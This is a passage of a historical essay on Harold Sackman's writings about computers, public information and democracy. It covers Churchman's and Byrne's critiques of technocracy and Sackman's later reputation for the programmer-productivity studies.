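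A sceptic replies that objective information about social policy does not exist, and that information is a commodity people use to make others act as they wish. In Churchman's example from the Vietnam War, one man tells Americans that the North Vietnamese massacred 60,000 Catholics, while another tells them that American bombing killed as many North Vietnamese civilians. Each wants a reaction for or against the war and has to choose the right moment, because the news will have less effect the second time. The sceptic argues that a more powerful information system would give some groups a better tool for manipulating the public, and that a single public system must end in civil war or fascism, so there should at least be competing ones.

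The sceptic's prediction of civil war or fascism is hard to take seriously without some account of how it would happen, but the sceptic's argument about facts is better. Even someone who says only true things has to select them, as the *New York Times* does when it leaves out news it finds uninteresting, and present them in some context. A forecast that the Soviet Union will produce more engineers than the United States sounds different during an alarm about the arms race. This is a problem for Sackman, who shared Dewey's faith that the public would govern itself better with free access to social knowledge, because an information utility could give everyone equal access to a selection that somebody else had made.

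Churchman sympathised with the sceptic, but he did not conclude that information can mean whatever one likes. He thought that some goals are morally legitimate and others are not, and that designers should make an explicit moral commitment before building an information system. In his view, nobody could claim to be an expert on morality, which he described as a matter of experience or even experiment, with everyone as both subject and observer.

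This is very close to Sackman's citizen-experimenter. The two men differed more over what designers owe the public before an experiment begins. Churchman complained that system scientists avoid moral questions by leaving them to managers or the public. Sackman's scheme leaves so much to public approval that it could give them the same excuse, though he too criticised scientists who hid behind their objectivity. Churchman was also gloomier about the public. "We are not mature enough to deserve the fruits of technological change", he wrote, but he did not explain how people who disagree about morality should decide what to build in the meantime.

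### Computer professionals and vendors

In *Computers and Human Problems* (1973), first published as the introduction to his 1972 collection with Borko, Sackman was more willing to assign blame. He wrote that the public had spent $100 billion on advances in computers in one generation and had received little humane benefit. He complained that vendors left out user training and testing, and he accused university computer scientists of winning respectability with esoteric subjects while ignoring people and social problems. If he was right, evaluation had a more basic problem than who evaluates the evaluators, because vendors had agreed not to use evaluators at all.

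Sackman still thought that experiments with a community information utility held great promise for letting people take part in social planning, but he had also begun to recommend more ordinary remedies. In *Computers and Social Choice*, Sackman (1972) called for professional certification, safeguards for users, public utility regulation and introductory courses at every level of school. He predicted that computer services would create a new kind of individualism, and argued that society had to shape it instead of leaving it to the marketplace. He made these sensible proposals without waiting for a social experiment, so in practice he seems to have accepted that people can know some of the right checks beforehand.

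### What Sackman feared

In the 1968 paper, Sackman feared that a group of people, a "new technological meritocracy", would take over information power and push the public aside. He thought neglect could bring this about without any plot. Most people had never dealt directly with a computer, and computer scientists had been able to treat human values as somebody else's subject. He argued that refusing to think the problem through was itself a philosophical position, one that could amount to passivity or drift.

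Sackman also mentioned two frightening images, George Orwell's Big Brother and the Golem of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In Jewish legend a golem is an artificial servant, and in some versions it turns on its maker. Sackman used both images to show why the idea of social control by computer terrified people, then turned immediately to Dewey's faith in democracy. He did not discuss a computer acting against its operators. The closest he came was describing a system that can no longer do its job, such as a time-sharing computer with too many users.

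Sackman's 1967 book may have gone further and discussed machines escaping human control. Rosove quotes it on education, and Byrne draws on its treatment of real time and the philosophy of science, but neither shows whether it did.

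## How reviewers, critics and historians treated the book

The *Canadian Psychiatric Association Journal* reviewed the book in April 1969, on page 227. A library catalogue lists the review as *Book Review* (1969) and gives the book's title incorrectly as *Computers, Systems Science, and Evolving Science*. The record doesn't include the reviewer's name or any of the text, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the book.

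The choice of journal is understandable, since SDC had grown out of a psychologist's experiments on people working under stress, and Sackman judged computers by what people managed to do with them. Librarians also disagreed about the book's subject. The Library of Congress classed it with digital computers, under QA76.5, while a German economics catalogue lists it under system science, data processing and society. Journals can easily overlook a book that spans so many fields.

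A search for the book's correct title could miss this entry because the title is garbled. Other reviews may also be listed under garbled titles, or may be in journals whose back pages nobody has indexed. The shortage of known reviews is therefore poor evidence that readers ignored the book.

Byrne, at Indiana University, used Sackman's book much more in *Evolution and Revolution*, although he was arguing with somebody else. His latest sources date from November 1970, so he was writing at least three years after Sackman's book came out.

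### Byrne's case against technocracy

His opponent was Alistair Taylor, who wanted to explain social change with general systems theory, which looks for features that systems of every kind share. Taylor also borrowed the idea of complementarity from physics. Physicists can treat matter as waves or particles, depending on the problem, and Taylor thought evolution and revolution could similarly be complementary models of social change.

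Byrne replied that this gives people no guidance on what to do. He asked whether they should push for evolution today and revolution tomorrow. A physicist can switch between two descriptions of an electron, but a farm worker deciding whether to join an uprising has to choose. Byrne also distrusted Taylor's stance as a neutral observer, arguing that other people will use an observer's findings as they wish and that an observer who does not object has tacitly approved.

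Byrne's own account of society starts from power. Some people are strong enough to make others accept an arrangement, and it lasts as long as the others accept it. Knowledge alone does not give anyone power over others, but when two sides are otherwise evenly matched, the better informed side wins. Before the Second World War, the knowledge in greatest demand was how to make things more efficiently. Since then, he wrote, it has been how to gather, interpret and restrict information. With computers, people can turn data into real-time control over any process they can model.

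Byrne discussed Sackman's "real time science" as one of several tools for regulating social change. He did not object to the tools themselves, and he thought that keeping scientific discoveries from having any effect on society would be as disastrous as misusing them. But he worried about technocracy, in which a small international elite decides what is good for everyone, with advice from technicians. He complained that governments chose these advisers almost entirely for their technical knowledge, even when the question was how society should use a technology.

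Everyone else risks what he called marginalization, in which industry no longer needs the labour of millions of people and pushes them aside. Writers who admire modernization fail to notice this. His main example is Venezuela, which produced about 13 percent of the world's oil in 1960. Oil accounted directly for at least a third of the national product, and the Dutch and American companies that controlled it employed about 60,000 people. At least thirty times as many worked in agriculture, which contributed 7 percent of the product, and more than 200,000 migrants from the countryside were living in makeshift hovels in Caracas.

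When people in this position revolt, defenders of the system call the revolt unprovoked. Byrne thought this ignored everything that had come before, and that the rebels are usually the ones reacting. In October 1960 the Venezuelan government arrested three leaders of a left-wing movement after the movement's newspaper published an editorial. By Byrne's account, the editorial said that a popular insurrection could not succeed, but the government claimed that it had advocated one, and a handbook for the US Army repeated the government's version. About 2,000 students protested the arrests, government forces violently suppressed them, and some fled to the hills and started a guerrilla movement.

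This story bears directly on Sackman's hopes for public information and illustrates Churchman's earlier objection that somebody always selects the facts. If Byrne is right, about 200 American military advisers went to Venezuela with a false account of how the fighting began, and free access to the handbook would have spread the mistake further. Byrne relied mainly on one writer, James Petras, for these events, so the example needs a second source.

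Byrne ended by warning of a century of "paupercide", in which the people in control would let the unproductive die and kill those who got in the way. He admitted that this might sound like paranoia, but thought the evidence for it was growing.

The poverty was real, but he did not show that computers had much to do with it. The oil companies needed contracts and a cooperative government, and no real-time system appears in his account of the arrests or the guerrilla war. At most, his examples show what powerful people were already doing without one. That is a reason to worry about giving them better tools, but it is far from proof that the tools would produce the result he feared.

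He also got the origin of real time science wrong. He traced it to the problem of destroying the multiple warheads of approaching missiles, but SAGE was a defense against bombers. A bomber takes hours to arrive, so a crew has time to judge whether it is hostile. A defense against missiles would have to leave much more to the machine, so starting from missiles makes real time control look more like rule by technicians.

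### What Byrne took from Sackman

Sackman's name appears only in the essay's notes, in eight of the 104, and most of these are bare citations. Byrne refers readers to pages 206 to 300 of the book for real time science and to pages 505 to 550 for the philosophy of science. He cites it again, alongside Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), to support the view that the most important component of modern science is the man-machine system, a person working with a machine. In another note, he cites it for the idea that a major change in a society's industrial and technological base will change who controls that society.

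Two of the notes are more revealing. In one, the source of the remark about "pragmatist overtones", Byrne explains what he meant by "critique". He wanted social theory to return to criticising society and cited Sackman's book in support, so he treated Sackman as an ally, at least on method.

The other note lists writers who believed that rich countries were getting richer and poor countries poorer, including Sackman (pages 583 and 584 of his book). To illustrate the gap, Byrne put average annual income in 1960 at $50 in India and $2,000 in the United States. If both doubled in a decade, India would have grown just as fast, but the difference would have widened from $1,950 to $3,900.

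Sackman also cited pages 583 to 594, where he wrote that people with computers were making Francis Bacon's maxim "knowledge is power" true of the whole planet. He seems to have discussed the growth of information power and the gap between rich and poor countries within a few pages of each other, near the end of the book. If so, he was at least aware of the problem that troubled Byrne most.

### Whether the charge fits Sackman

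Sackman proposed the kind of social regulation that Byrne distrusted, so it is fair to ask how well the charge fits him, even though the essay is not an attack on him.

Much of Byrne's criticism does not apply to Sackman. Taylor's offence was to pose as a neutral observer, which Sackman himself criticised scientists for doing. Sackman's "technological meritocracy" is close to the technocratic elite in Byrne's essay, but Byrne demanded that people who regulate society accept criticism, set goals and change direction periodically. On paper, Sackman's scheme provides for all of this through published results, competing experiments and public approval. It is also much more detailed than Byrne's alternative. Byrne hoped for "a deliberate and concerted effort" by everyone who saw the danger and had turned that insight into political power, but he did not say how they would gain that power.

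Sackman's safeguards protect the public, by which he meant the citizens of a democracy. Suppose American voters approve, after a fair and open experiment, a computer system that helps oil companies run their foreign wells with fewer workers. A Venezuelan who loses his job has no vote on the system and no say in the agency that monitors it, so the checks and balances could all work as intended and still not help him.

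Byrne also argued that once two societies have regular and formal dealings, counting them as two "borders on pure fiction". If he is right, the American public is only part of the public that the experiment affects, which makes the problem worse for Sackman. Even if a democracy has to draw its boundary somewhere, foreign governments may not speak for the people outside it. By Byrne's account, the oil companies needed to do little more than pay royalties to be welcome in Venezuela, so asking its government for consent would not have protected the migrants in the hovels.

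Byrne made a similar point about the United States, where some people were exploring space while far more suffered from chronic malnutrition. He thought it hard to prove that the explorers owed nothing to the deprivation of the others. But the burden of proof was his, and he gave no evidence that the hungry would have eaten better without a space program. The example is still awkward for Sackman because he used manned spaceflight as one of his main models of a successful experiment, and a spacecraft can pass every test without anyone asking what else the money could have bought.

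Sackman and Byrne also differed on how information becomes power. Sackman thought it came from linking information directly to action, so he wanted to open that link to everyone. Byrne thought superior knowledge decides a contest only when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched. If he was right, a free computer terminal would be least useful to the people who most need help. For example, tenants who could see the same housing records as their landlord would still have to pay the rent he set.

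Sackman could answer that citizens would use his systems to vote as well as to read. That answer is good only where courts and police will make the landlord obey the vote, and the computer system cannot supply them. Sackman's proposals are therefore more convincing for a society that is already fairly democratic than for the places that worried Byrne.

### Historians and Sackman's later reputation

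It is unclear how much historians have used the book. Because Sackman worked at SDC, it should be good evidence of what people there believed, but it is weaker evidence that SAGE did its job well. Historians can learn how SDC built and tested its systems from Baum's company history, Benington's account of the programming and the review of BUIC III by Searle and colleagues. Those works are mainly about getting large systems to run, whereas Sackman drew a social philosophy from the experience. His book is probably most valuable as a source for the history of ideas, which is how Byrne used it.

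Sackman is probably better known today for his experiments on programmers than for the book. Frederick Brooks cited the experiments in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a widely read collection of essays on managing software projects, to show how far the best programmers outperform the worst. Sackman's most famous number, a 28-to-1 ratio between the best and worst programmers, was a by-product of a study with a different purpose. In 1999 the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt was still trying to correct that ratio, in a report whose title calls it a "legend".

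Sackman remained interested in social questions. In 1978 he reviewed *The Delphi Method* (1975), a collection on a forecasting technique in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In 1981 he published *The information rich versus the information poor*. The title suggests that he had come to worry about unequal access to information, which he had once hoped a public utility would prevent.
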